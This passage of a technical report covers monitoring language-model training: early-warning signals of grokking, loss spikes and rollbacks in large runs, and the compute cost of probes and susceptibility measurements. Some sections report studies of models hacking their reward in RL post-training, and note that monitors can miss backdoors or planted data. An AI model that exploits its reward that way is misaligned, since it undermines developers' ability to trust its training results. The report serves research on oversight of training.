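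*PolyPythias* (2025) gives some reason to think this would work for language models. It applied the same method to Pythia models trained from several random seeds and found that, for a given size, most changes of state happened around the same step across seeds. Maps from smaller models could also help predict those of larger ones. Two runs of the 410-million-parameter model took unusual routes. Leaving the expected route is a plausible trigger for extra tests, but the map reflects only coarse statistics of the weights and would probably miss a narrow skill or a backdoor.

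### Signals before grokking

Grokking is a convenient test for early warnings because training accuracy is already perfect and so cannot signal the later jump in test accuracy. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) proposes a measure called the commutator defect. To compute it, one updates the weights on data batch A and then batch B, then starts again from the same weights and updates on B and then A. The defect is the distance between the two resulting sets of weights, divided by the sizes of the updates. If it is large, the order of the data matters, which means the loss surface is strongly curved.

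Xu counted the signal as present when the median defect passed both 20 and ten times its starting level. In a task where the model translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, 12 of 13 runs grokked, and the signal appeared before grokking in 11 of those 12. In a task about nested brackets, the signal appeared before grokking in all 15 runs that grokked. The largest of these models had about 1.5 million parameters.

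Nearly every run grokked, so the experiments provide little information about how often the signal appears without grokking following. The lead times are also hard to use. In the slowest runs, the lead was 90–97% of the training time before the jump, so the signal appeared too early for the developer to know when to look. For the command task, Xu fits the lead as 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18. This gives a lead longer than the whole run for any model that groks after about 39,000 steps. The formula therefore can't hold across the range, since one of the runs took 115,000 steps.

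In *ILDR*, Golwala (2026) tested a different signal and used it to change training during the run. In the network's second-to-last layer, examples with the same answer gradually cluster together. The signal is a ratio that compares the distance between clusters with the spread inside them, using held-out examples. The alarm goes off when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala chose this threshold on one run and then kept it.

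In all eight random seeds, the alarm came before grokking, by an average of 950 steps with a standard deviation of 250. The total size of the weights, an older indicator, changed about 450 steps after grokking. In a harder task based on permutations, the alarm came 14,800 steps before the jump, and even the weight size changed 12,600 steps before it. When the alarm goes off, a jump could therefore be 400 steps away or nearly 15,000.

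In the live tests, the alarm triggered a change in the optimizer's settings, which let Golwala bring the jump forward or delay it. The alarm also stopped some runs automatically, which saved 18.6% of the steps up to grokking, but those runs ended before the network had reached 95% accuracy. These tests show that a program can act on an internal signal in time, but they are limited evidence about the signal itself, since a fivefold increase in the learning rate might well move the jump when applied at other moments too. The method also requires labelled examples of the task, so somebody must already know which ability to expect.

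A transition can also be a loss of ability. Prakash (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained two small networks far beyond the usual point and saw test accuracy fall back to chance while training accuracy stayed perfect. The collapse was accompanied by unusual patterns in the weights, which can be found without any data. Barez and colleagues caution that grokking experiments differ from language model pretraining in dataset size, weight decay and number of passes over the data, and that nobody has shown that the experiments' quantitative results carry over.

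### Slow recovery before a tipping point

Physicists and ecologists have a more general theory of early warning. A system close to a tipping point, such as a clear lake about to turn murky, recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In the simplest model, each deviation from equilibrium is a fraction a of the previous one plus new noise of variance σ². The variance of the deviations is then

σ² / (1 − a²)

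and the correlation between successive deviations is a. As a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples. One can look for both effects without knowing what lies beyond the tipping point, which would be very attractive for unanticipated capabilities.

Training fits the theory's assumptions poorly, though. The theory describes a system near equilibrium under slowly changing conditions, whereas a model in training changes constantly. The learning rate and batch size also affect how much the loss fluctuates. And if noise triggers a sudden change without the equilibrium weakening first, there is no such warning. Song and colleagues use related ideas from physics to describe Pythia-1.4B, but the quantities they measured at individual checkpoints jumped in the same interval, so neither gave advance warning.

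### Dashboards in reinforcement learning

Engineers already watch live signals during reinforcement learning. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) lists what to check first for common symptoms. If the reward rises while evaluation scores fall, Verma looks at the parts of the reward separately. If the randomness of the model's outputs collapses and then explodes, Verma checks the spread of rewards and the length of the answers. In one run the reward climbed as hoped for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so an alarm on the reward alone would have been useless.

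*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same pattern in models that answer questions about images. When models were rewarded only for correct formatting, their reward on chart questions rose 4.7-fold but their accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. The paper advises developers to monitor how much of the gain in reward comes from answers that a more reliable judge rejects. Developers can run a change-point test on the gap between the reward and the more reliable judge's score. This gap has a natural baseline and should be less affected by general improvement than either score alone.

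Two recent papers try to predict the change before the run starts. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which half of the model's sampled attempts exploit the reward, and predicts that step from the full training recipe. The starting model alone is not enough to predict it, because a model that exploits the reward more often at first can take longer to reach that point. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) recorded its predictions before training, including a 90% interval for the step at which the change would occur. Its models could exploit either of two known weaknesses in an AI judge. Combining how often the model tried each exploit with how often that exploit fooled the judge identified which one would become dominant for all nine starting checkpoints. The judge's error rate alone identified it for two checkpoints, and the model's rate of trying each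 exploit alone identified it for four.

A live monitor could use these forecasts. In Adams and MacKay's algorithm, H doesn't have to be constant, so a developer could raise it inside the predicted window and get an earlier alarm there without more false alarms in the rest of the run. A developer can't predict a window for a loophole that nobody has thought of, so in that case H has to stay low throughout.

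## Loss spikes in large training runs and what they signal

A loss spike is a sudden, usually brief rise in the training loss. It is the one pretraining signal that developers already watch around the clock and act on, sometimes by throwing away days of work, so it shows how an alarm works in practice. Spikes also raise the safety question of whether they ever mean that the model has learned something new.

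### How developers have dealt with spikes

Google's engineers saw repeated loss spikes in 2022 while training PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. After each spike, they went back to a checkpoint from before it, skipped a few hundred batches of data and resumed training. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the spikes did not return when the engineers trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint. This suggests that bad data alone did not cause them. Meta's team, which published its logbook for OPT-175B, also went back to earlier checkpoints and lowered the learning rate. The developers of GLM-130B changed how the model trained its embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors.

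Some later runs were more stable. DeepSeek reported that it trained DeepSeek-V3 without a rollback or an irrecoverable spike. Moonshot AI reported no spikes for Kimi K2, and credited an optimizer that shrinks the attention weights when attention scores grow too large.

Other teams still have loss spikes. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-parameter model, calls them difficult to eliminate completely. It distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push benchmark scores close to the level of random guessing. When the training program detected a spike, it skipped the update and put the data back into a later batch. If the spike continued, the program lowered the learning rate.

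*LLM360 K2* (2025) describes the same two kinds of spike in a 65-billion-parameter model (unrelated to Kimi K2) and suggests why short spikes are mostly harmless. The gradient norm, the overall size of the change computed from the data, is usually large during a spike. Developers cap it, so the weights move only a little. In spikes of more than 100 steps, however, some of the gradients were small enough to fall below the cap. The team rolled training back to before two such spikes.

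Ignoring a wide loss spike can ruin a run. In the chemistry models of *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), the loss jumped and did not recover by itself, so an unmonitored run would have continued without converging.

### An alarm in use

The most detailed records come from the K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. In *K2-V2* (2025), a report on a 70-billion-parameter model, the team measured how abnormal each step's loss was by comparing it with the recent past:

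z = (loss − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here m is the median loss over a trailing window of about 1% of the run, and MAD is the median distance of the losses in that window from their rolling median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the noise is normally distributed. Medians are useful here because an earlier spike hardly changes them. The team counted a step as a spike when z was above 5, which normally distributed noise would cause about once in 3.5 million steps.

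*K2-Horizon* (2026) applies this rule to a family of six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. An episode begins when z passes 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps. A rollback here means rewinding training by more than 250 steps, the normal gap between checkpoints. "Erased" episodes are those that occurred in stretches of training the team later discarded.

| Run | Steps | Episodes kept | Episodes erased | Share in first 40% of run | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
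|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 | 3,761 |

Size alone doesn't explain these numbers, since the 7B model had far more trouble with spikes than the 32B one. The timing of the spikes follows a clearer pattern. In K2-V2, the vast majority came in the first 40% of training. In the six K2-Horizon runs that held the learning rate at its peak, only 43% to 67% came that early, compared with the 40% expected from an even spread. In the 0.9B model, whose learning rate fell during training as K2-V2's had, the spikes were again concentrated early. The team suspects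 that the constant learning rate kept spikes coming, which is plausible, although the 0.9B model also differed in size, data and batch size.

The live monitor used a simpler rule than the z-score. Every 30 minutes it checked the recent losses for ten consecutive steps above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2. If it found them, it restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the spike. A looser rule, with five steps above 0.95 and one above 0.99, only sent engineers a message. These thresholds suit phase 1 of the largest model, where the loss was near 0.9. In phase 2 the team changed the data, and the average loss never fell much below 0.98. With the same settings, the looser rule would have sent messages almost constantly. Fixed thresholds are easy to understand, but someone has to reset them whenever the data change.

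The team also tested whether the gradient norm gives earlier warning, and found that it does so only in the last ten steps before a spike. When the norm is one standard deviation higher over those steps (on a log scale), the odds of a spike are 1.9 times as high in phase 1 and 1.8 times as high in phase 2. They found no measurable warning in the 90 steps before that. Even the late warning is of limited use because spikes are rare. In phase 1 they began on at most one step in about 790, so a gradient norm two standard deviations above normal would raise the chance to about 1 in 220 per step. The team adds that the late rise may be the beginning of the spike itself.

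One stretch of phase 1 shows that even an obvious loss spike can be hard to respond to. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500 and spiked again. Of six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked within the next few steps. Engineers then went back to step 196,000, and training passed the spot without trouble. But new spikes appeared later, and the run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past them.

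The team deliberately let the monitor restart from the same checkpoint any number of times, so that an engineer would see from repeated failures that the checkpoint itself was suspect.

This system works even when nobody knows what caused a spike, because everyone agrees on what a healthy loss looks like and can see within minutes whether a restart has restored it. There is no similarly agreed standard or quick check for an alarm about an unanticipated capability.

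### What causes a spike

**Curvature too high for the step size.** Take a model with one weight w and a loss of ½aw², where a is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

new w = (1 − ηa) × w

With a learning rate η = 0.1 and curvature a = 19, each step multiplies the weight w by −0.9, so w changes sign each time but shrinks. With a = 21 the factor is −1.1, and after 30 steps the loss is about 300 times as high. The swings grow when a exceeds 2/η, which is 20 here. In a real network, they can carry the weights into a flatter region, where the loss falls again. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) compares this to a ball thrown out of a stiff valley.

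An alarm that goes off when the highest curvature reaches 2/η could give false warnings, because exceeding this limit doesn't by itself show that training is about to diverge. In a small transformer, Farid found several directions with curvature 5% to 14% above the limit, while the curvature along the step actually taken was right at it.

**Optimizer estimates that lag.** Most developers use the optimizer Adam, which divides each weight's update by the square root of a running average v of its past squared gradients:

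new v = β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × (gradient)²

With β₂ = 0.999, v averages squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000 steps. If the gradients become very small, v shrinks by about 0.1% a step, to 37% of its old value after 1,000 steps. Adam's updates are then 1.65 times as large for the same gradient. This has the same effect as raising the curvature, so training can cross the stability limit even though the loss surface hasn't changed. The resulting spike produces large gradients, which raise v and shrink the updates, and the loss comes down.

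*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports this sequence in a transformer with about 10 million parameters. Before each of seven spikes, v shrank at almost exactly the rate β₂ implies. Sustained periods above the curvature limit matched all seven spikes, though noise between batches made it hard to predict exactly when one would start. Lowering β₂ reduced the spikes. However, the K2-Horizon models still had hundreds of spikes with β₂ = 0.95. That setting averages over only about 20 steps, so a decay lasting a thousand steps can't explain them.

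**Growing attention scores.** An attention head scores the earlier tokens and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Scores of 2 and 1 give shares of 73% and 27%. If the weights grow until the scores are 40 and 20, the first token gets nearly all of the attention. An update that reverses the order of the scores then moves nearly all of it to the other token, whereas with the smaller scores it would have moved only part. A common remedy is to rescale the vectors used to compute the scores. Chen and colleagues did this in all their runs to rule out this cause.

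**Numerical precision.** Chen and colleagues studied the model's last layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. Adam tends to push the average logit steadily in one direction because it treats rare and common tokens differently. With exact arithmetic this would be harmless, because adding the same number to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities.

Developers save time by computing in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. That is enough to distinguish logits of 1.2 and 1.4. If both increase by 100, however, the format rounds 101.2 to 101 and 101.4 to 101.5. Rounding alone has widened the gap from 0.2 to 0.5 and changed the odds between the two tokens from 1.2:1 to about 1.6:1.

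In models with 28 million parameters, the precision of the last layer determined when training failed. Runs that computed that layer entirely in bfloat16 failed first, runs that mixed bfloat16 with a more precise format failed later, and runs that used the more precise format throughout stayed stable for all five random seeds. Chen and colleagues call these failures "time-bomb" spikes because the loss looks healthy for most of the run and then rises permanently. The rounding error grew by orders of magnitude beforehand, which gave advance warning of a breakdown in training but not of a new behaviour. Three remedies, including training the last layer with a simpler optimizer than Adam, kept the error small.

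They also produced fast spikes, from which the loss recovers, in models without adjustable scaling in their normalization layers. A few tokens accounted for most of the rise in these spikes. In the worst case, the model had to predict the rest of "Commandery" after "Command" and put nearly all its probability on "ible", for a loss of 610 nats. Replacing "Command" with a comma cut the loss to 12.7 nats. Ignoring the worst 0.2% of tokens removed the visible spikes, but the model learned less well. Skipping every batch with an extreme loss and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only delayed the next spike.

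This helps explain what happened with PaLM and near step 199,500 of K2-Horizon. Particular data can set off a spike, but only if the weights and optimizer are already in a vulnerable state. Restarting from just before the spike restores nearly the same state, but after a longer rollback, the weights and optimizer may be in a different state when training reaches the same data.

Chen and colleagues caused the spikes by using unusually high learning rates in models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that the results may not apply to large runs. They also note that the usual remedies work even when the cause is unknown. For most spikes in large models, nobody knows which of these mechanisms was responsible.

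### Whether a spike means that the model has learned something

A loss spike looks quite different from a developmental transition. When induction heads formed, the loss fell faster for a while and stayed down. In a spike, the loss rises and, if training recovers, returns to its earlier level. A model that is reorganizing could in principle get worse before it gets better, so a spike doesn't completely rule out a new mechanism. Comparing the model before and after the spike is more informative than the shape of the loss curve.

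There is some evidence from small networks that spikes can help. *Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks* (2023) found that a spike moved the weights further from their starting values and made neurons line up in fewer directions, which may help a network generalize. But the experiment used all the data at every step, so there was no noise from batches. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* compared a small transformer before and after its spikes and found outcomes ranging from better generalization to no generalization at all.

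Researchers once linked a pattern of repeated spikes, the "slingshot", to grokking. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) traces slingshots to low-precision arithmetic. Slingshots appeared in six of the seven combinations of network and dataset tested, including ordinary image classifiers. A spike around the time a model learns something may therefore have a purely numerical cause.

In language models, the comparisons mostly link loss spikes to damage. Of the 50 runs in *PolyPythias*, the only two with loss spikes were also the only two that followed unusual training paths, and their final scores were clear outliers. Their weights had begun to deviate long before their scores fell, so the spikes may have been a symptom of an earlier problem. Even so, the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably from its weights.

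A jump in loss can be an early sign of damage during fine-tuning. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) started from eleven versions of a reasoning model and trained each on a new task. The loss more than doubled after a single update for versions that had been trained repeatedly on the same solutions, while it fell for all the others. Across the eleven, a higher loss after that update was associated with a larger drop in accuracy by update 20 (correlation −0.84). One version's accuracy fell from 61.7% to 45.1% after two updates and to 3.1% after twenty. Most of the damage came after the jump in loss, so a developer who stopped at once could have avoided it. The loss before the first update was a poor predictor of the damage, so developers have to begin training to get the warning.

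There seems to be no published case in which a loss spike led anyone to a new capability, a memorized passage or a backdoor. For planted documents, it is easy to see why. Suppose one gibberish document of 1,680 tokens, with a loss of 12.2 nats per token, appears in a K2-Horizon batch of 33.6 million tokens with an average loss of 0.9. It raises the batch's loss by

(1,680 / 33,600,000) × (12.2 − 0.9) ≈ 0.0006

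In the team's example, a rise from 0.89 to 1.07 had a z-score of about 15, so a typical fluctuation was about 0.012. The planted document's effect is a twentieth of that.

Benchmark scores can also change sharply while the loss stays smooth. During mid-training of the 3.7B K2-Horizon model, its scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a maths test, fell by about 28 and 15 percentage points, with no spike in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested. A monitor that started capability tests only after a spike would have missed the drop.

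Evaluators can reasonably treat a spike, then, as numerical or optimizer trouble unless something else suggests otherwise. A simple check would be to record the loss on a probe set just before the spike and again after it. If the losses on all kinds of text return to their earlier trend, there is little reason to look further. If the loss on some group of tokens ends up much lower than before, evaluators should find out why. The LLM360 K2 team has published checkpoints from just after its two worst spikes, and outsiders could compare them with the checkpoints from the repaired run.

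### What rollbacks do to the record

Rollbacks complicate any study of how a model developed. In phase 1 of the largest K2-Horizon model, 184 of the 267 spike episodes (69%) happened on branches that the team later discarded. In phase 2 the share was 35%. Someone who looked only at the history of the final model would see less than a third of the phase 1 episodes.

When a developer restores an earlier checkpoint and replays training, a skill the model acquired on the erased branch may appear at a different step, or possibly not at all. A log that simply appends new measurements will contain two values for the same step, and a token-loss trajectory drawn from it will show a jump that occurred in neither branch. Each measurement therefore needs a label for its branch as well as its step. The developer also has to reset any cumulative-sum alarm to its total at the restored checkpoint, or it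 will count evidence from the erased branch.

Some remedies for loss spikes also change which data the model trains on, or when. If the developer skips a batch, the model may never train on a passage that the data log lists. The procedure in *Every FLOP Counts* makes the model train on the passage later than planned. Either change would mislead someone trying to predict memorization from the number and timing of copies.

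Discarded branches can also be useful because they repeat the same stretch of training. If the loss on a group of tokens drops at the same step on both branches, the change is probably not an accident of one path. If it drops on only one, either the timing depends on chance or the alarm was false. Researchers normally have to train several models to learn this, but a developer who keeps the measurements from the discarded branch can learn it without extra training.

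## What monitoring would cost at frontier scale

A spike monitor like the one for K2-Horizon takes almost no extra compute, because training already computes the loss. Other measurements can take more compute than the training run itself. This section compares them using illustrative estimates for a hypothetical frontier model with 50 billion active parameters (the weights used to process any one token), trained on 30 trillion tokens.

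Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter. Learning from it takes about six, because the training program also has to work out how to change the weights. Training therefore takes

6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

*ZGCM-1* reports training a 7-billion-parameter model at a sustained speed of about 585 trillion operations per second on each H100 GPU. At that speed, the example needs about 4.3 million GPU-hours, or 18 days on 10,000 GPUs. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that costs about $8.5 million. A much larger model would probably run less efficiently, but this hardly changes the costs below when they are expressed as shares of training.

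### Keeping the losses that training computes

The training program calculates a loss for each of the 30 trillion tokens but normally keeps only averages. Storing every loss at two bytes each would take 60 terabytes, probably about half as much as the text itself. The number format matters a little, because between 2 and 4 bfloat16 records losses in steps of about 0.016, while float16 uses steps of about 0.002.

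However, the model trains on each token only about once, so this record contains no token-loss trajectories. If the loss is 1.9 on a chemistry paper in the first week and 1.7 on a different one in the second week, the model may have learned some chemistry, or the second paper may be easier to predict. Averaging over thousands of similar documents helps distinguish these explanations until the developer changes the data mixture.

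The record is more useful for looking things up afterwards. If someone discovers a set of planted documents, the developer can check how well the model predicted each one when it appeared in training. The record also includes several measurements for passages with many copies, which could help with a memorization watch list.

### Measuring a fixed probe set

To get trajectories, the developer has to measure the same text repeatedly. With 10 million tokens and 1,000 checkpoints, this takes

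2 × 50 billion × 10 million × 1,000 = 10²¹ operations

or about 0.01% of training. That is roughly 475 GPU-hours, or $950. The losses themselves fit in 20 gigabytes. An event that affects one token in 10,000 would change about 1,000 tokens in this set, but a skill that matters once in 100 million tokens would probably not appear in it at all. A probe set of a billion tokens would cover more rare skills for about 1% of the training cost.

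The splitting method from *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* also requires the slope of each token's loss along many directions. These slopes can be estimated by moving the weights slightly in each direction and measuring the loss on the probe set again. For 50 directions, this takes 50 extra passes per checkpoint, or about 0.6% of training compute in total, plus the compute needed to choose the directions.

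The gradient features that Eichin and colleagues used to predict memorization are practical only for a watch list. Calculating a gradient for every passage in the corpus takes as many operations as training the model again, and the developer would have to do this at each checkpoint. A watch list of 100,000 passages of 64 tokens each takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per checkpoint, twice as many as the probe set takes.

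Automated capability tests also take fairly little compute. Suppose evaluators train a copy of each of 100 checkpoints on 100 million tokens so that it follows instructions, then test each copy on 50,000 questions, with 10,000 tokens per answer. This takes about 0.1% of the operations used in training. GPUs generate text less efficiently than they process it, but even if generation were ten times less efficient, the total would be below 1%. The scores would still be somewhat noisy. On a test of 1,000 questions with a score near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points, so a change of 2 points between checkpoints may be due to chance. Threat simulations with human novices mainly require people's time, which these figures leave out.

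### Susceptibilities for each component

Susceptibilities, which link the loss on a token to one component, cost far more because the developer has to measure the probe set again for every sample of nearby weights. With four chains of 100 draws, one component at one checkpoint takes

400 × 10¹⁸ = 4 × 10²⁰ operations

Each component needs its own draws, which Baker and colleagues call the main limitation on scaling. Estimating susceptibilities for 1,000 components takes 4 × 10²³ operations per checkpoint, or 4.4% of the compute used for training. After 23 checkpoints, the developer would have used more compute on susceptibilities than on training the model.

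The same estimate in a more general form is

share of training ≈ (components × draws × probe tokens) / (3 × training tokens)

The number of parameters cancels out, so the measurement takes a smaller share of the compute when a model trains on more text. This is why the method looks so compute-intensive in small models. For the 3-million-parameter model in *Patterning*, measuring one checkpoint took about three times as much compute as training, and the full induction experiment took about 500 times as much.

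A frontier model may have many more than 1,000 components, though. The largest *K2-Horizon* model has 61 layers with 48 attention heads each, or 2,928 heads. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, with 192 experts to choose from in each of 58 layers, or 11,136 experts. If the model in our example had the same layout, measuring every head and expert at a single checkpoint would take about 62% as much compute as training.

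There are several ways to reduce the cost. The table includes the cost of the SGLD steps, assuming one step per draw on about 16,000 tokens:

| Measurement | One checkpoint | 20 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 components, 10 million tokens | 4.4% | 89% |
| 100 components, 10 million tokens | 0.4% | 9% |
| 1,000 components, 100,000 tokens | 0.07% | 1.3% |
| 100 components, 100,000 tokens | 0.007% | 0.13% |
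| Draws shared by all observables, 10 million tokens | 0.004% | 0.09% |

**Fewer components.** *Patterning* reports similar results in its small model after leaving out many of the attention heads. That is encouraging, but developers monitoring for unanticipated changes can't know in advance which heads are safe to leave out.

If the probe set were cut to 100,000 tokens, an event that affects one token in 10,000 would affect only ten. The compute savings also shrink as the set gets smaller, because the SGLD steps already account for a third of the total at this size. If the sampler took 50 steps between draws, they would account for nearly all of it.

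*Patterning in Practice* varies the whole reward model and uses losses on parts of a benchmark as its observables, so the same draws can serve all 15 observables. The resulting susceptibilities show which training examples affect which benchmark results, but they no longer identify a component, and someone has to choose the benchmarks first.

In the same study, data weights calculated on a 9-billion-parameter model also reduced bias in models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, without new sampling. A developer could similarly use a smaller model to choose which components and texts to watch, but would still have to measure the large model to find out whether something had gone wrong in the large model's training run.

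When only one attention head varies between passes, the output of the layers before it stays the same. The developer can store that output once and start each new pass from it, which saves about half the computation on average. At K2-Horizon's width, storing the output for 10 million tokens takes about 120 gigabytes.

A sensible compromise is to track token losses throughout the run and estimate susceptibilities only after an alarm, on the affected tokens. This takes more compute than the number of affected tokens suggests, because each token needs its context. If an alarm flags 1,000 tokens in separate texts, each with 1,000 tokens of context, every pass processes a million tokens. For 100 components, the investigation would use about 0.04% of the training compute.

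### What researchers have paid

The roughly 110 training runs in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* took 1,178 GPU-days on A100s, an older type of GPU. Of these, 133 GPU-days went to the study that followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 billion tokens. Training that model takes about 2.7 × 10²¹ operations, enough to account for nearly all of the 133 GPU-days, so recording the token losses must have added little compute.

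Baker and colleagues report spending around $2,000 to estimate susceptibilities for all 384 heads of Pythia-410M at one checkpoint, and around $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B. At $2 an hour, the 133 GPU-days above would cost about $6,400, so measuring one checkpoint of a model this size costs nearly as much as training it. Our example trains on 100 times as many tokens as Pythia, so the same measurement would cost about 1% as much as training. That is reasonably close to the 4.4% above, given that the number of components and the probe set differ. Baker and colleagues find that measuring a series of checkpoints, spaced more widely as training goes on, usually costs about as much in total as training.

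An LLC estimate for a whole model takes much less compute. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports about 3.5 hours on one H200 GPU for Pythia-6.9B, with four chains of 100 steps. If compute grows in proportion to active parameters, our example would need about 25 GPU-hours per checkpoint, and 1,000 checkpoints would take about 0.6% of the compute used for training. But the estimates may not be very informative, because in all the Pythia models with at least 160 million parameters, the LLC rose smoothly through training, without the plateaus that marked stages in the 3-million-parameter model.

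These extrapolations assume that a larger model doesn't need many more draws. Timaeus found that a few hundred draws over a handful of chains often gave consistent results even in models with billions of parameters, but consistent results can still be wrong. With standard settings, SGLD chains strayed too far in Pythia-1B, and fixing this could raise or lower the compute needed.

### Running the measurements during training

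If our example has the same ratio of total to active parameters as the largest K2-Horizon model, it has about 800 billion parameters, which take up 1.6 terabytes at two bytes each. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the developer would have to spread one copy over at least 12 GPUs, and probably 16. Timaeus reports that sampling needs more memory than training, because the sampler must also store its starting point, but that the usual ways of splitting a model across GPUs keep this manageable. Its rule of thumb is that anyone who can train a model can also sample from it.

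Expert routing may be harder to handle. The susceptibility studies discussed here used dense models, in which every token passes through all the weights. In K2-Horizon's largest model, each token goes to 8 of the 192 experts in a layer, so a batch of 16,000 tokens gives a typical expert only about 700 tokens for estimating a slope. A small change in the weights can also send a token to a different expert, and the token's loss may then jump, whereas the theory behind the LLC assumes a smooth loss. A developer could keep the routes fixed while sampling, but would then miss changes in the routing itself, which might be part of what the model has learned.

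Routing can add noise to ordinary token losses too. In some designs, each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens per batch, so the loss on one token depends on the others processed with it. The developer should use the same batches at every checkpoint.

**Storage.** The weights of K2-Horizon's largest model take up 758 gigabytes. The team published 68 checkpoints of it, which total about 52 terabytes if they are all the same size. Storing the weights from 1,000 checkpoints of our example would take 1.6 petabytes. To resume training exactly, the developer also needs the optimizer's state, which can bring each checkpoint to about 11 terabytes.

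It would make sense to keep a few dozen checkpoints permanently, for measurements that someone thinks of later, and the most recent ones temporarily. After an alarm, the developer could save the checkpoints on either side of the change before the training program overwrites them.

**Delay.** With 1,000 checkpoints in 18 days, a new one arrives every 26 minutes. Sixteen GPUs could process the probe set in about two minutes, plus the time to load the weights. A full susceptibility measurement would take 190,000 GPU-hours, or about eight days on 1,000 extra GPUs, and training would advance by almost half the run in that time. Limiting the measurement to 100 components and 100,000 tokens cuts it to about 18 hours on 16 GPUs. Running components and chains in parallel can speed it up, but the draws within a chain must run one after another.

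**Staff.** If the monitor raises 100 alarms during the run, the number of false alarms in the earlier example with grouped tokens, and each takes half a day to investigate, the investigations would take 50 working days. Finishing them within the run, which lasts less than three weeks, would require about four people working on them full-time. Someone also has to be available at night if an alarm might pause the run. Language models could do much of the first reading, but a person would presumably still decide whether to stop a multimillion-dollar run.

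People have to read the tokens to interpret a token-loss alarm, which makes it harder to keep training data secret. Companies regard this data as valuable, and some of it may be private or licensed. They could let outside evaluators work on company computers, or give them only the losses and broad labels such as "Python code", though labels are much less informative than the text. The probe set must also be kept secret. If its text leaks into the training data, the losses on it will fall because the model has memorized it. An attacker who knows what it contains can also check that a planted behaviour leaves no trace there.

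### Interpretation as the tighter limit

The difficulty of interpreting the results limits the use of token losses and capability tests much more than the computing they require. Measuring susceptibilities for every component at every checkpoint would take too much computing, but a developer who was confident that the method worked could run a reduced version. Baker and colleagues see the complexity of larger models as another obstacle, though a less certain one than the computing. They don't expect the simple analysis that found the induction circuit to be enough in models that have learned more complicated patterns.

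Gordon and colleagues found 510 clusters in Pythia-14M. Twenty checkpoints with that many clusters each would already give more than 10,000 to interpret. A language model can label them, but deciding which changes matter for safety is harder. Wang and colleagues could not fully explain the spacing fin even in a model with only 16 attention heads.

More compute doesn't necessarily make a measurement easier to interpret. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* reports a rank correlation of 0.64 between the LLC estimates for Pythia-1B's components and the effect of removing each component, measured on artificial bracket strings. The correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not worked out the circuit. A developer watching for unanticipated capabilities usually wouldn't know the circuit either.

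The measurement that takes less compute is sometimes also easier to interpret. In *Patterning in Practice*, 2,504 of the 77,012 training pairs had identical susceptibilities because the software had cut off both answers, leaving nothing to compare. The reward model must give both sides of such a pair the same score, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.693, whatever the weights are. A developer could have found the fault by sorting the ordinary losses and noticing 2,504 copies of the same number.
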